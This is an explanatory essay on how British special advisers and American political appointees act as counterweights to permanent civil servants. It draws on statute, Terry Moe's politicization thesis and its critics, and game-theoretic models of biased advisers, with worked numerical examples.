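# Special advisers and political appointees as counterweights to permanent officials

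## Who advises ministers and presidents, and what a counterweight is for

Elected leaders in Britain and the United States govern through permanent officials, usually called career officials in America. These civil servants are appointed on merit and stay when the government changes. Both countries adopted this arrangement in the nineteenth century to get away from patronage. *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, traces the British system to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which called for appointment on merit, entry by examination and a civil service that kept out of politics. The US Congress created its merit-based civil service with the Pendleton Act of 1883. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) notes that some opponents of the act feared officials with protected jobs would respond less to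 political direction.

That fear has lasted, and leaders in both countries have responded by bringing in their own people. In Britain these are mainly special advisers, temporary civil servants whom a minister chooses and who need not be appointed on merit or be politically impartial. The first arrived in 1964, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. In the United States they are political appointees, officials chosen by or for the president who normally leave with the administration. Either can serve as a counterweight, meaning a person or unit loyal to the political leader whose purpose is to offset permanent officials' advantage in information, time and numbers.

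### Why ministers depend on officials

British ministers do not stay long in their posts. In October 2023, Baroness Neville-Rolfe said in a written answer that chancellors of the exchequer and foreign secretaries had each served an average of 699 days, a little under two years, over the previous ten years (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Some posts turn over faster. The Institute for Government's *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot about the last six decades in UK politics* finds that since 1997 the post of chief secretary to the Treasury has had 23 holders, four of whom left within six months, and that 25 people have served as junior housing ministers. The institute's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation* reports that Burnham replaced all eight ministers in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, when he formed his government in July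 2026.

When a new secretary of state, the minister who heads a department, has to make a decision in the first month, officials write a paper that describes the problem, sets out some options and usually recommends one. The minister picks from that list, so the officials who wrote it have already decided which options the minister will not consider. According to Institute for Government guidance, the minister's private office, a small team of permanent officials, runs the diary and the ministerial boxes (the papers the minister has to read). Officials therefore also have a large say in how much time the question gets. Other officials then carry out the decision, and officials report on how it went, so the same organisation supplies the options, the facts for judging them and the account of the results.

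This can happen even when officials act in good faith. An official who has spent fifteen years on farm subsidies will have firm views about what can be done, and a new minister cannot easily tell those views from facts. By convention, ministers do not normally see the papers of a previous government of another party, and the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) extends the convention to their advisers. A minister who wants to know why a reform failed under that government therefore has to ask the officials who worked on it.

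One obvious remedy would be to let ministers choose their senior officials. Witnesses to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* inquiry objected that this could, in time, damage the civil service's ability to serve successive governments. Lord Turnbull worried that ministers would install people they already knew. The objection is serious because the next party in power will want to remove officials its predecessor trusted as its own, and the government will lose their institutional memory.

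Special advisers are a compromise in which permanent officials keep their posts and the minister gets an adviser who works alongside them. The Cabinet Office presents advisers as a protection for officials' impartiality, because a known partisan can give the political advice that a permanent official might otherwise be asked for. This is a reasonable argument about party work, but it does not address whether one or two newcomers can offset what a department knows.

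### Four jobs

A counterweight can do four jobs, and they call for different skills.

One purpose of a counterweight is to supply independent information. British advisers may give expert advice, do long-term policy thinking and deal with outside interest groups, all of which can bring the minister facts that did not come through the department. They may also ask officials for data and internal analyses, which are useful but come from the people whose advantage the adviser is there to offset. To check an official paper independently, the minister relies on what the adviser already knew or can find out elsewhere.

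Challenging official advice, by contrast, requires no new facts. An adviser with time to read the draft can ask why an option is missing or what the cost estimate assumes. Under the Cabinet Office code, advisers can meet officials to discuss advice and can "review and comment on – but not suppress or supplant" it. The restriction is aimed at gatekeeping, in which an adviser controls which official advice reaches the minister and in what form. It is hard to enforce because, even if an adviser suppresses nothing, sending a paper back three times with comments may mean that the minister receives a version the officials who wrote it would not have chosen.

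After a decision, the adviser's next job is to check that officials carry it out. The Cabinet Office does not list this as a separate task, but advisers can attempt it because they may convey the minister's instructions and priorities to officials and ask what has happened since. They can order officials to work faster only by invoking the minister.

Finally, advisers do party political work that permanent officials may not do, such as adding party content to speeches, briefing the party's members of parliament and giving journalists a partisan account of the minister's views. A minister who trusted the department completely would still need someone for this. The number of advisers is therefore a poor measure of how much counterweight a minister has, because some may spend their time talking to newspapers rather than checking the department's figures.

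### The British rules

Parliament defined the post in section 15 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. A special adviser to the UK government is a member of the civil service who meets four conditions:

- A minister selected the adviser personally, to assist that minister.
- The prime minister approved the appointment.
- The minister for the civil service (in practice the prime minister again) approved its terms.
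- Those terms end the appointment when the minister leaves the office in question or, if earlier, at the end of the day after polling day at the next general election.

According to the official notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, ministers need not appoint special advisers on merit through fair and open competition. But section 16 of the Act requires the government to report to Parliament each year on how many advisers there are and what they cost. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) puts them at 0.03 per cent of the civil service.

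Because an adviser's job ends with the minister's, the adviser is often as new to the department as the minister is. Some advisers follow the same minister from post to post, the Institute for Government notes, which deepens trust but doesn't teach them about the next department. A new adviser gives the minister more time, but brings years of experience in the subject only if the minister happened to hire a specialist.

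Advisers serve the prime minister and the government as a whole as well as the minister who chose them, and the prime minister can end an appointment at any time by withdrawing consent. Under the Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2026), the prime minister's chief of staff shares responsibility for discipline with the appointing minister. So an adviser whom a minister appoints to balance the officials may sometimes also help the prime minister monitor that minister.

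Section 8 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires every version of the code for special advisers to contain three prohibitions. Special advisers may not authorise the spending of public funds. They may not exercise any power over the management of the civil service, except over other special advisers. And they may not otherwise use statutory powers or the prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the name of the Crown.

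The official *Commentary on Sections* defines "management" narrowly as line management, including appraisal, reward, promotion and discipline. Advisers may direct the daily work of officials whom departments assign to support them. They may also offer views for those officials' appraisals, but other civil servants must write them. The Institute for Government reads the rules as a whole to mean that advisers can give civil servants tasks but cannot be their managers.

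A 1991 Order in Council (a legal instrument that ministers make through the Crown) allowed advisers to hold posts "only for the purpose of providing advice". In 1997 the new Labour government made an exception that let up to three advisers in the prime minister's office manage permanent officials. Gordon Brown revoked the exception in 2007, and in 2010 Parliament put the general ban on advisers managing permanent officials into statute.

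On 29 July 2026, officials replaced the model contract for special advisers but left the code of September 2024 in place, according to the update history on the Cabinet Office's *Special advisers* (2010) page. The Cabinet Office's web page for the code carries the July 2026 date, but the rules of conduct are unchanged. The new contract differs from the Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2024) in two substantive ways. Collective agreements with recognised trade unions now apply to advisers' terms of employment, whereas the old contract recorded that no service-wide agreements were in force. Applications from the most senior advisers to take outside jobs after leaving now go to the Civil Service Commission, which took over this role from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. The code still names the old committee, so the two documents disagree. Neither change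 affects what an adviser may do in office.

Ministers have found other ways to bring people in. Departments can hire outsiders for up to two years under exceptions to the merit rules. After the 2024 election, the Labour government used these exceptions to hire some people it might otherwise have made special advisers. Those recruits must follow the ordinary civil service code. Between 2013 and 2016, ministers could also set up Extended Ministerial Offices, which could combine permanent officials, special advisers and outsiders chosen by the minister.

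### The American layers

A US president's political appointees work at several levels of each agency, with career officials among and beneath them. The Senior Executive Service is a corps of federal managers who rank between the Senate-confirmed appointees at the top and the ordinary civil service. Most of its members are career officials, but a minority are political appointees, and the two may hold the same rank.

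| Post | Who chooses | How long they stay | Place in the hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate-confirmed appointee | The president, with the Senate's consent | Normally until the administration leaves | Heads a department or bureau, or holds another senior post |
| Appointed member of the Senior Executive Service | The administration, without a Senate vote | Normally until the administration leaves | Manages programs and staff |
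| Career member of the Senior Executive Service | The agency, on merit | Stays when the president changes | Manages programs and staff |
| Schedule C appointee | The administration, without a Senate vote | Normally until the administration leaves | Junior confidential or policy support job |
| British special adviser | The minister, with the prime minister's approval | Until the minister leaves the post, or just after an election | Beside the hierarchy, with no command over permanent officials |

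The case for putting appointees in charge of bureaus (the operating units inside departments) rests on their not having spent their careers there. In the account that Lewis draws from earlier scholars, career executives tend to start low in a bureau, spend much of their working lives there and become experts in its subject. Appointees are less likely to be specialists or to share the bureau's outlook, and they know better what elected politicians want. The opposing school prefers a manager who knows the subject, because the staff will find that manager harder to mislead. On that view, an outsider sent to control the experts has the same gap in knowledge as the president.

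### Advising and commanding

A British special adviser works alongside the civil service hierarchy, while a US political appointee usually runs part of it. This difference is the main reason the two countries' experience is hard to compare.

An adviser's power comes from the minister. Officials act on an adviser's request because they believe the minister wants it, a belief the minister can strongly reinforce. The Institute for Government observes that some advisers have more influence in a department than its junior ministers, because the secretary of state chose the adviser and often did not choose the junior minister. If the minister stops listening, the adviser loses that power. An appointee who runs a bureau, by contrast, has authority of her own. She can set priorities and direct staff without consulting the president on each decision, which the president would not have time for.

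When a special adviser resigns, the minister loses a confidant but the department's chain of command stays as it was, whereas an appointed bureau chief's resignation leaves the bureau without a head. Lewis cites research that links the higher turnover in appointee-led agencies to gaps in leadership and mixed signals about goals. British advisers can also do harm, chiefly by distorting what the minister hears, but the statutory bans prevent them from mismanaging a program.

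The contrast has exceptions. A Schedule C appointee in a support job is much like a junior special adviser, and presidents have White House advisers who work outside the departments. Still, the contrast limits which evidence from one country applies to the other. Lewis compared federal programs under appointed bureau chiefs with programs under career ones. Nobody can make that comparison for British special advisers, because they cannot legally head a bureau.

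### Three tests

Whether a counterweight worked is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

One test of a second source of advice is whether it gave the leader better information. It passes if the minister or president learned something true and relevant that officials had left out, or caught a mistake in time. It fails if the adviser filtered out good advice or confidently gave wrong information. This is the hardest of the tests to apply from outside, because it depends on what the leader would have known without the adviser.

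Control usually means that policy moves towards the leader's wishes. A leader can gain control without being better informed. For example, an adviser who keeps unwelcome papers off the minister's desk may well speed up the minister's policy while leaving the minister worse informed about it. Policy can also move towards the leader's wishes when those wishes are unwise.

It is hard to judge whether an agency's work got better or worse, because people define good performance differently. Lewis points out that for an administration's own officials, it has to include responsiveness to the president's agenda, while members of Congress and an agency's clients are likely to define it differently. If the measure of performance includes responsiveness, political control is counted twice, once as control and again as performance, and an agency that carries out the president's agenda badly can still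 appear well run.

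## The argument that presidents must politicize, and the replies to it

The best-known explanation of why American presidents keep adding counterweights is the political scientist Terry Moe's 1985 chapter *The Politicized Presidency*. According to the summary in Wolf's *Neutral and Responsive Competence* (1999), Moe regards this strategy as a rational and inevitable response to the president's situation, even though it has clear disadvantages and has not been especially successful. His argument is about presidents' incentives, so evidence that political appointees do damage doesn't refute it unless the evidence also gives presidents a reason to stop appointing them.

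### Moe's argument

Moe's argument starts with voters, who hold the president responsible for how the whole government performs, including agencies the president barely directs. The president's re-election, standing with opinion leaders and place in history all depend on looking like a successful leader of that government, according to notes on the chapter in Wikisum, an archive of summaries by political science graduate students.

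Presidents therefore want officials who respond to them. The traditional ideal for an office that advises the president is neutral competence, meaning expert work of equal quality for whichever party governs. Moe contrasts it with what he calls responsive competence, meaning staff skill that serves the president's political needs. A budget analyst with neutral competence will tell any president what a farm subsidy would cost and whether it would work. The president also wants someone to find a version that Congress will pass before the midterm elections. According to Lewis in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009), Moe sees the president as primarily a politician, who cares less about effectiveness than about having a responsive staff.

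But presidents cannot redesign most of the government. Congress creates agencies by statute, and the law protects most of their employees from dismissal. Gailmard and Patty (2007) point out in *Slackers and Zealots* that sizable groups now have a strong interest in keeping many of these protections.

So presidents work on the parts they can change. They centralize, moving decisions from departments to the White House, where the staff serve at the president's pleasure. They also politicize, adding appointees to agencies or placing them deeper in the hierarchy. The methods Moe lists are bending civil service rules, proposing small reorganizations and pressing Congress for amendments that open more posts to appointees.

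Moe expects every modern president, Republican or Democrat, to politicize the bureaucracy, because the incentives come with the office. He also rejects the usual complaint that centralization and politicization destabilize government. He argues that critics should consider that a neutral bureaucracy would make the president weak.

I think the weakest link is the move from accountability to responsiveness.

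If voters punish presidents for agencies' mistakes, a president has a strong reason to care whether agencies are competent. Moe's conclusion then holds only if voters reward the appearance of leadership at least as much as results, or if career officials will keep agencies competent enough no matter who is appointed above them. Several of Moe's critics dispute the second condition.

### The Bureau of the Budget

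Moe's main example is the Bureau of the Budget, founded in 1921 and renamed the Office of Management and Budget in 1970. Its central mission was economy and efficiency, which put it at odds with presidents who wanted new and expensive programs. As Wolf retells Moe's history, Roosevelt and Truman generally had to accept the bureau's limits, while Kennedy and Johnson often turned to political advisers instead. Nixon and Reagan took over the office by putting partisans in its top posts, willingly giving up neutral competence for responsiveness.

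Nixon's wider record fits Moe's argument particularly well because Nixon tried other approaches first. Lewis writes that he publicly let his cabinet secretaries choose their own subordinates and tried to draw appointees into White House working groups. When this did not make the departments responsive enough, he built a counter-bureaucracy in the White House. After the 1972 election he replaced existing appointees with loyalists and placed others deep inside agencies.

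Reagan had more power over appointments because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 had expanded it. He used this power, along with reorganizations, program cuts and natural vacancies, to gain control of environmental and social welfare agencies. The political scientists Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman found that top managers, both career and appointed, were more Republican and more conservative in 1986–87 than in 1970.

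The budget office's later history may have other causes, however. *OMB the Presidency and the Federal Budget* (Pfiffner 2022) links growing partisan polarization and a focus on deficits to the shift from bottom-up to top-down budgeting. Unlike the incentives in Moe's theory, which come with the modern presidency, these pressures changed over time. Rudalevige (2023) adds that civil servants still dominated the office after 1970. Presidents had taken control of the top of the office but kept a large career staff below, a milder outcome than the sacrifice Moe describes.

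Hugh Heclo wrote about the problem of neutral competence at the budget office in a 1975 article, ten years before Moe's chapter. Lewis counts him among the scholars who argue that centralization and politicization hurt performance. In their view, appointees often arrive poorly prepared and leave before they can finish long-term plans, and career officials grow cynical after serving several of them. Paul O'Neill, a former deputy director of the budget office, made the case for neutral competence to its staff in 1988. He said presidents need "a point of institutional memory and neutral competence" that survives a change of administration. A new president who wants to cut a program can then ask someone who watched the last attempt.

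All of this is compatible with Moe's argument that a president who finds the experts unresponsive will make little use of their memory. Wolf disputes that argument by re-examining the bureau from 1939 to 1948, when Moe thinks presidents were frustrated with it but had no alternative. He finds that Roosevelt and Truman expanded the bureau's staff and authority and regularly sought its professionals' advice on policy as well as administration. He concludes that they relied on it by choice, and that its responsiveness did not appear to reduce its neutral competence.

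This is good evidence that the two kinds of competence can coexist, since presidents would hardly enlarge an office that was obstructing them. But the period favors that conclusion. The bureau grew from barely 40 professional staff in the mid-1930s to about 600 after a decade in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff agencies around the White House, according to the Miller Center's *'The instruments with which to work'*. Most of them must have joined under Roosevelt or Truman, both Democrats. Moe could fairly reply that the harder test came in 1953, when a Republican president inherited them.

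### Why officials stop learning the job

Other critics accept Moe's account of what presidents want but ask what they lose by pursuing it. Gailmard and Patty address this with a model of how officials become experts. Much of what an official learns, such as an agency's accounting system or the details of its policies, is worth far less in any other job, so she will make the effort to learn it only if she expects to stay and use it.

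Their model has two periods and two players, a legislature and an official. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards. Jobs outside government pay more. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning the range of policies the official may choose from, and it can give experts more discretion.

A slacker never invests in expertise and leaves for the better-paid job. A zealot becomes an expert and tries to stay if

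(1 − pz)G + p(H + r − w) > c

The cost of becoming an expert is c, p is the chance that an official who wants to keep her job can do so, and z is the share of zealots among potential officials. Government pay is r and outside pay is w. G is the zealot's gain from making policy with full information in the first period. H is how much more she values the policy she makes if she stays on as an expert with wide discretion than the policy an uninformed official would make within the first period's narrower limits.

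Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 5, G is 3, H is 7, z is 0.5 and outside jobs pay 1 more. If p is 0.9, the left side is 7.05 and the zealot invests. If p is 0.2, it is 3.9 and she doesn't. This result depends partly on Gailmard and Patty's assumption that expertise never repays its cost in a single period, which is reasonable for knowledge that is useful only in one agency.

Lewis uses the model's logic to argue against politicization, although the model does not include political appointees. Appointees routinely get the best-paid and most influential jobs. When career officials can no longer reach those jobs, people have less reason to join the civil service, train or stay. Adding a layer of appointees can therefore lower H in the formula, even if everyone below them keeps a secure job.

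Gailmard and Patty's model also supports Moe's argument. In it, either nobody becomes an expert, or zealots do and use their discretion to pursue their own policy goals. A corps of disinterested experts is impossible, because people without policy goals never find expertise worth acquiring. A president who suspects career experts of having an agenda would therefore be right in this model. When an official's goals are far enough from the politician's, the politician does better to give the official no discretion and do without her expertise.

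Pay and promotion rules may also limit the damage. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model these rules and find that well-designed ones can partly make up for politicians' inability to commit to not meddling.

### Why weak agencies are harder to control

If politicization does lower an agency's competence, the president may end up with less control over it as well as worse performance. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) shows how, using a model of governments whose officials have low capacity, meaning a limited ability to produce the results they intend. For example, a senior official may write clear rules about who gets a pension while her subordinates pay their friends and turn away people who qualify.

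A companion chapter by Huber and McCarty, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, describes the mechanism. A law permits a range of results. The official aims at a policy, but the result misses her target by a random amount, which can be larger in a less capable agency. If the result falls outside the legal range, she may be caught and penalized.

In a capable agency, the official can avoid the penalty by aiming inside the range the law allows, so the threat works. In a weak agency, she may aim inside the range and land outside it, or the reverse. Her choice of target then has less effect on whether she is punished, so she has less reason to move away from the policy she prefers. When the expected penalty is small, doubling the largest possible error halves how far any law can pull her from that policy. The problem may persist, because Huber and McCarty also find that leaders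 of low-capacity governments have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts.

To answer Moe, this argument also needs separate evidence that appointees lower capacity, which Lewis tries to provide with his estimates of program performance. Moe could answer that appointees may raise it. In the model, capacity can be low because senior officials cannot control their subordinates, and presidents place appointees deeper in agencies partly to supervise those subordinates. Political selection can also produce experts. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy*, even at the height of the patronage era politicians took it for granted that an expert should run the Steamboat Inspection Service, though they packed the Post Office with loyalists. The Steamboat Inspection Service is only one agency, however, and the Post Office example is less encouraging.

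### Who quits and who waits

In *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) focus on centralization rather than appointments. They begin with career officials who left the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017, some after more than thirty years, and then model when such officials quit.

An official and a president can each work on a policy proposal, and more effort makes a workable one more likely. If the official wants policy to move right and the president wants it to move left, the official makes no effort, because the president would reject anything she likes. If the president's own staff produce a workable proposal, the president imposes it, and the official must decide whether to carry it out. She can quit and keep what Cameron and de Figueiredo call "clean hands", or stay in the hope of shaping policy under a friendlier president.

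Moderates are the most likely to quit. Every official on the right loses the same amount by staying, since they all see policy move the same distance in the wrong direction. But officials who want a big change could gain more by waiting, so an extremist may find it worthwhile to stay through a hostile presidency when a moderate does not. In the model, a slacker replaces anyone who leaves, so as the parties alternate in power, agencies lose their motivated moderates and keep extremists and slackers.

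Centralization also discourages officials who agree with the president about the direction of policy. When the White House works harder on a proposal, most of these officials work less, because their own effort is less likely to matter. Total effort is still higher than if only one side had worked.

Yet Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude, as Moe does, that presidents have strong incentives to centralize. By the time an official quits, the president already has the policy, and the official's replacement will carry it out. The harm falls on the next president, who inherits the weakened agency. This conclusion assumes that presidents care only about the current term and that officials cannot sabotage a policy they dislike. A president who expects to serve eight years, or who worries about leaks and delay, has more reason for restraint.

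The prediction about moderates is also uncertain. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite research that finds more officials leave after a change of party, especially senior officials and those whose views differ most from the new president's. This supports the general idea that politics drives people out, but it does not fit easily with a model in which the most extreme opponents tend to stay.

### Does presidential control serve the majority?

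Moe's warning about a weak president can also be made on democratic grounds. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so more presidential control should bring policy closer to what the majority wants. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that this is wrong even if officials have no special expertise and don't respond to voters.

His reason is that Republican presidents are usually to the right of the median voter, the person in the middle of the electorate, and Democratic presidents are usually to the left. Presidents may therefore match the majority's position on average even though each one misses it. An agency that changes slowly reduces the swings between them.

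Sharing power between presidents and an agency can bring policy closer to the median voter, even when both are equally far from that voter. Suppose the median voter's preferred policy is at 0, presidents alternate between −1 and +1, and the agency is always at +1. If either the presidents or the agency decide everything, policy is always 1 away from the voter. If policy is instead set midway between them, it is at +1 under one president and at 0 under the other, so the average distance falls to one half.

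Stephenson defends only a moderate amount of insulation. He argues that the best amount falls if presidents track majority opinion more closely or the agency is more biased. It also falls if voters' preferences shift quickly, or if serving them requires sudden and dramatic changes in policy. Moe could say that Roosevelt's presidency was such a time.

Moe's prediction holds in any case, because a president at −1 wants policy at −1 and has no reason to want the compromise. The median voter is the one who gains from dampening. Stephenson's argument is a reason why Congress and the courts might protect agencies from a president who behaves as Moe expects.

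### Appointments as rewards

Lewis objects that Moe and his successors misread many of the appointments. Presidents lead their parties and face heavy pressure to find jobs for campaign workers, donors' candidates and party staff. The White House has separate staff to find positions for these people, apart from the recruiters who look for someone to fill a given policy post. Under Kennedy, one group of aides managed patronage while another, led by Sargent Shriver, looked for people to direct the executive branch. Patronage was handled by the Office of Priority Placement under Clinton and the Office of Political Affairs under George W. Bush.

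The two motives, control and patronage, should produce different patterns of appointments. A president who wants control would send appointees to the agencies whose views differ most from the president's own. A president who wants to reward supporters would favor agencies whose views are close to the party's, because supporters have relevant experience and want to build careers there. A young Republican from a business lobby has better prospects at the Commerce Department than at the Labor Department, and will probably prefer it too.

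Lewis looked for these patterns in the change from 2000, Clinton's last year, to 2004, the end of Bush's first term. To classify agencies, he and a colleague sent a list of 82 of them to 37 academics, journalists and think-tank experts, and 23 replied.

| Agency's usual leaning | Change in appointees' share of managers | Change in average number of appointees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | +6 percentage points | +1.0 |
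| Moderate | +1 percentage point | +0.8 |
| Conservative | +2 percentage points | +0.3 |

The biggest increases came in liberal agencies, as Moe would expect of a Republican president. The evidence for patronage is that appointees' share of managers rose more in conservative agencies than in moderate ones, where a president seeking control would have had more to gain. But the gap is only one percentage point, and moderate agencies had the larger increase in the number of appointees. Lewis warns that he has few cases and that the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

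The changes differed by type of appointee. The number of Senate-confirmed appointees rose most in liberal agencies and fell in conservative ones, which suggests that Bush used his most powerful posts for control. The number of Schedule C appointees, who hold junior posts, rose by about the same amount in both. Lewis regards these jobs as the easiest to hand out as rewards, because they need no Senate vote, pay less and rarely involve managing anyone.

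Even these junior posts may serve a policy purpose. Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that Schedule C appointees may substitute for the expertise of career officials, whereas appointees who run agencies have to rely on it. A president who distrusts a department's analysts could use a few Schedule C appointees as a second source of advice.

Lewis also explains why presidents might politicize past the point where it helps them. Some knowingly trade competence for control, as Bush did when senior managers left the CIA under Porter Goss. A talented appointee may improve an agency for a while, and the damage may appear only under a second or third appointee. Politicians also confuse loyalty with ability, as when Lyn Nofziger, an aide to Reagan, said that "anyone who supported Reagan is competent."

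Lewis's main example of the cost is FEMA, the federal disaster agency, which he thinks patronage helped make less competent and harder to control. Moe could reply that rewarding supporters is one of the political needs a president has to meet, so his theory covers patronage. But that reply makes the theory much harder to test. Almost any pattern of appointments would confirm it if appointments to hostile agencies count as seeking control and appointments to friendly ones count as meeting political needs.

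## Models and experiments with two rival advisers

Moe explains why presidents want loyal staff, but a leader with loyal staff may still be badly informed. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this problem using models in which a decision-maker depends on an expert with slightly different goals. Later models add a rival expert, and experimenters have tested several of these models with students playing for small sums of money.

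### What one official can credibly say

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the version economists call "cheap talk", lying carries no penalty and the receiver cannot check the message. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist.

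Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood barriers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount she would choose if she knew all the facts is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Her official knows that amount and always wants to spend 0.1 more. She knows about his bias but not the amount.

She can't trust an exact figure from him. If the right amount is 0.4 and she trusts whatever he says, he will say 0.5. If she takes 0.1 off every figure, he will expect that and say 0.6, and so on.

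But he can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". She then spends the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the right amount is 0.2, he wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "below". If it is 0.4, he wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above". At exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which he says.

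A dividing line at 0.5 would be more useful to the minister, but the official would not always report truthfully. She would spend 0.25 if he said the right amount was below the line and 0.75 if he said it was above. When the right amount is 0.45, he wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he would do better by claiming that the right amount is above 0.5.

The line has to be where the amount he wants is halfway between the two amounts she might spend. This requires the upper range to be longer than the lower one by four times his bias, or 0.4, so the lower range is 0.3 long and the upper one is 0.7. Three ranges can't fit on the scale, which is only 1 long. Even if the lowest had almost no length, the next two would need lengths of about 0.4 and 0.8.

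With the two-way message, the minister misses the right amount by 0.145 on average. If she had no advice and always spent 0.5, she would miss by 0.25 on average. If she let the official decide, he would miss by only 0.1 every time. In this example, the information he cannot credibly give her leads to larger errors than his own preferences would if he made the decision.

The larger an official's bias, the less he could credibly tell her. An official who wanted only 0.02 more could credibly distinguish five ranges, while one who wanted 0.25 more could tell her nothing she would believe.

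### Adding a rival

The minister's ideal adviser wants exactly what she wants and knows everything the official knows, so she could believe everything the adviser said. Special advisers may come close to sharing her goals, but they rarely come close to matching the official's knowledge. The models mostly cover a different case, in which both experts know the truth and both are biased.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, she never gains from consulting both. For example, an adviser who also wants more flood barriers has no reason to correct an official who exaggerates the need for them. The minister could learn as much from the less biased of the two alone, though hearing both ask for more money may reassure her.

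If the experts are biased in opposite directions, the minister always gains from consulting both. An adviser who wants to spend less will point out when the official's figure is too high, and the official knows this when he chooses the figure. But the adviser would also like to object when the figure is right, and the minister cannot always tell an honest objection from a self-serving one. Krishna and Morgan find that two experts consulted in turn never reveal everything they know.

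Their remedy is to let the experts answer each other in an extended debate. The whole truth may then come out, because an expert has less to gain from a false objection when the other side can contest it. In a British department, the official's paper would go to the minister, the adviser would comment on it, and the official would answer the comments in front of her. If the adviser comments only on drafts, before the minister sees anything, the process lacks the official's rebuttal in front of her, which is what makes the adviser's objections trustworthy.

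All this assumes that the minister knows which way each expert leans and by how much. She may know this roughly about a special adviser she has worked with for years, but less well about an official she met last week. According to *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012), earlier theoretical work by Minozzi shows that when experts' preferences are private, rivals may either reveal what they know or "jam" each other. A jamming expert directly counters the opponent's message, so the receiver learns little from either.

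The experts may also agree on a story beforehand. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting several biased experts. If the decision-maker hears them privately, no procedure is both efficient and safe from experts who discuss their strategies first. Consulting them in turn and in public also fails when their preferences are fairly closely aligned.

This is awkward for British government, where the rules allow special advisers to discuss advice with officials before it reaches the minister. These discussions clear up misunderstandings and save the minister's time. But an official and an adviser who both want to avoid an embarrassing subject can also agree that neither will raise it. The minister then sees both signatures on the paper and assumes that the two reached their views independently.

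### Paying people to argue opposite causes

In the models so far, the experts know the truth from the start. In a department, someone has to work to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider the case for paying two people to argue opposite causes instead of asking one person to look into both.

Suppose a minister asks one official to find the reasons for and against closing a rural hospital. If he finds strong evidence on both sides, it may cancel out, and the hospital stays open, just as it would have if he had done nothing. If the minister can judge his work only by the decision it leads to, she can't reward him for the extra effort. If she rewards him for finding a reason to change policy, he has an incentive to hide the evidence against it.

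With two advocates, the minister can reward each for winning. The one who wants to close the hospital looks for evidence that it is unsafe, and the other for evidence that ambulances would take too long to reach the next hospital. Each will hide weaknesses in their own case, so the arrangement works only if the other has the time and skill to find them. One adviser facing a large team of officials may lack the time or skill. The minister could save money by asking for the case against closure only after she has seen the case for it, though the decision would take longer.

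Special advisers fit this model imperfectly. Their jobs depend on the minister, who often has a view before anyone examines the evidence. If she has already promised to close the hospital, her adviser gains little by finding reasons to keep it open. The permanent officials then have to argue for keeping it open, and if the adviser keeps their paper from her, no one else will make that case.

### When an adviser does more harm than good

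A real adviser makes mistakes as well as catching them. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects combine.

Suppose officials send a minister 100 submissions, the papers that ask her for a decision, and 20 of them hide something important. Her adviser reads them all and catches half of the 20, a gain of 10. The adviser also distorts one in ten of the 80 sound papers, a loss of 8, perhaps by misreading a cost estimate or cutting a warning that sounded like obstruction. If a missed problem and a distorted paper do equal harm, the minister is better off by 2.

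The gain is small and disappears if the adviser distorts 12.5 per cent of the 80 sound papers, which is 10 papers. An adviser who relies on the same sources as the officials is worse still, because they will usually miss any problem that doesn't appear in the department's data. If such an adviser catches 2 of the 20 problems but distorts sound papers as often as before, the minister is worse off by 6 than if she had hired nobody.

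| Invented case | Hidden problems caught | Sound papers distorted | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser with independent sources | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | +2 |
| Same adviser, more careless | 10 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 0 |
| Adviser who shares the officials' sources | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | −6 |
| Independent adviser, more candid department | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | −4 |
| Independent adviser, and officials may reply | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | +6 |

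The more candid department hides something in only 10 papers out of 100. The same adviser does net harm there, because there are fewer problems to catch and more good papers to spoil. A minister who distrusts her officials too much will therefore overestimate how much an adviser can help.

The last row assumes that officials see the adviser's comments and can persuade the minister to reverse half of the distortions but none of the adviser's correct objections. Letting officials reply triples the net gain, even though the adviser is no better. This illustrates Krishna and Morgan's point about rebuttal, although a real official would sometimes also talk the minister out of a correct objection.

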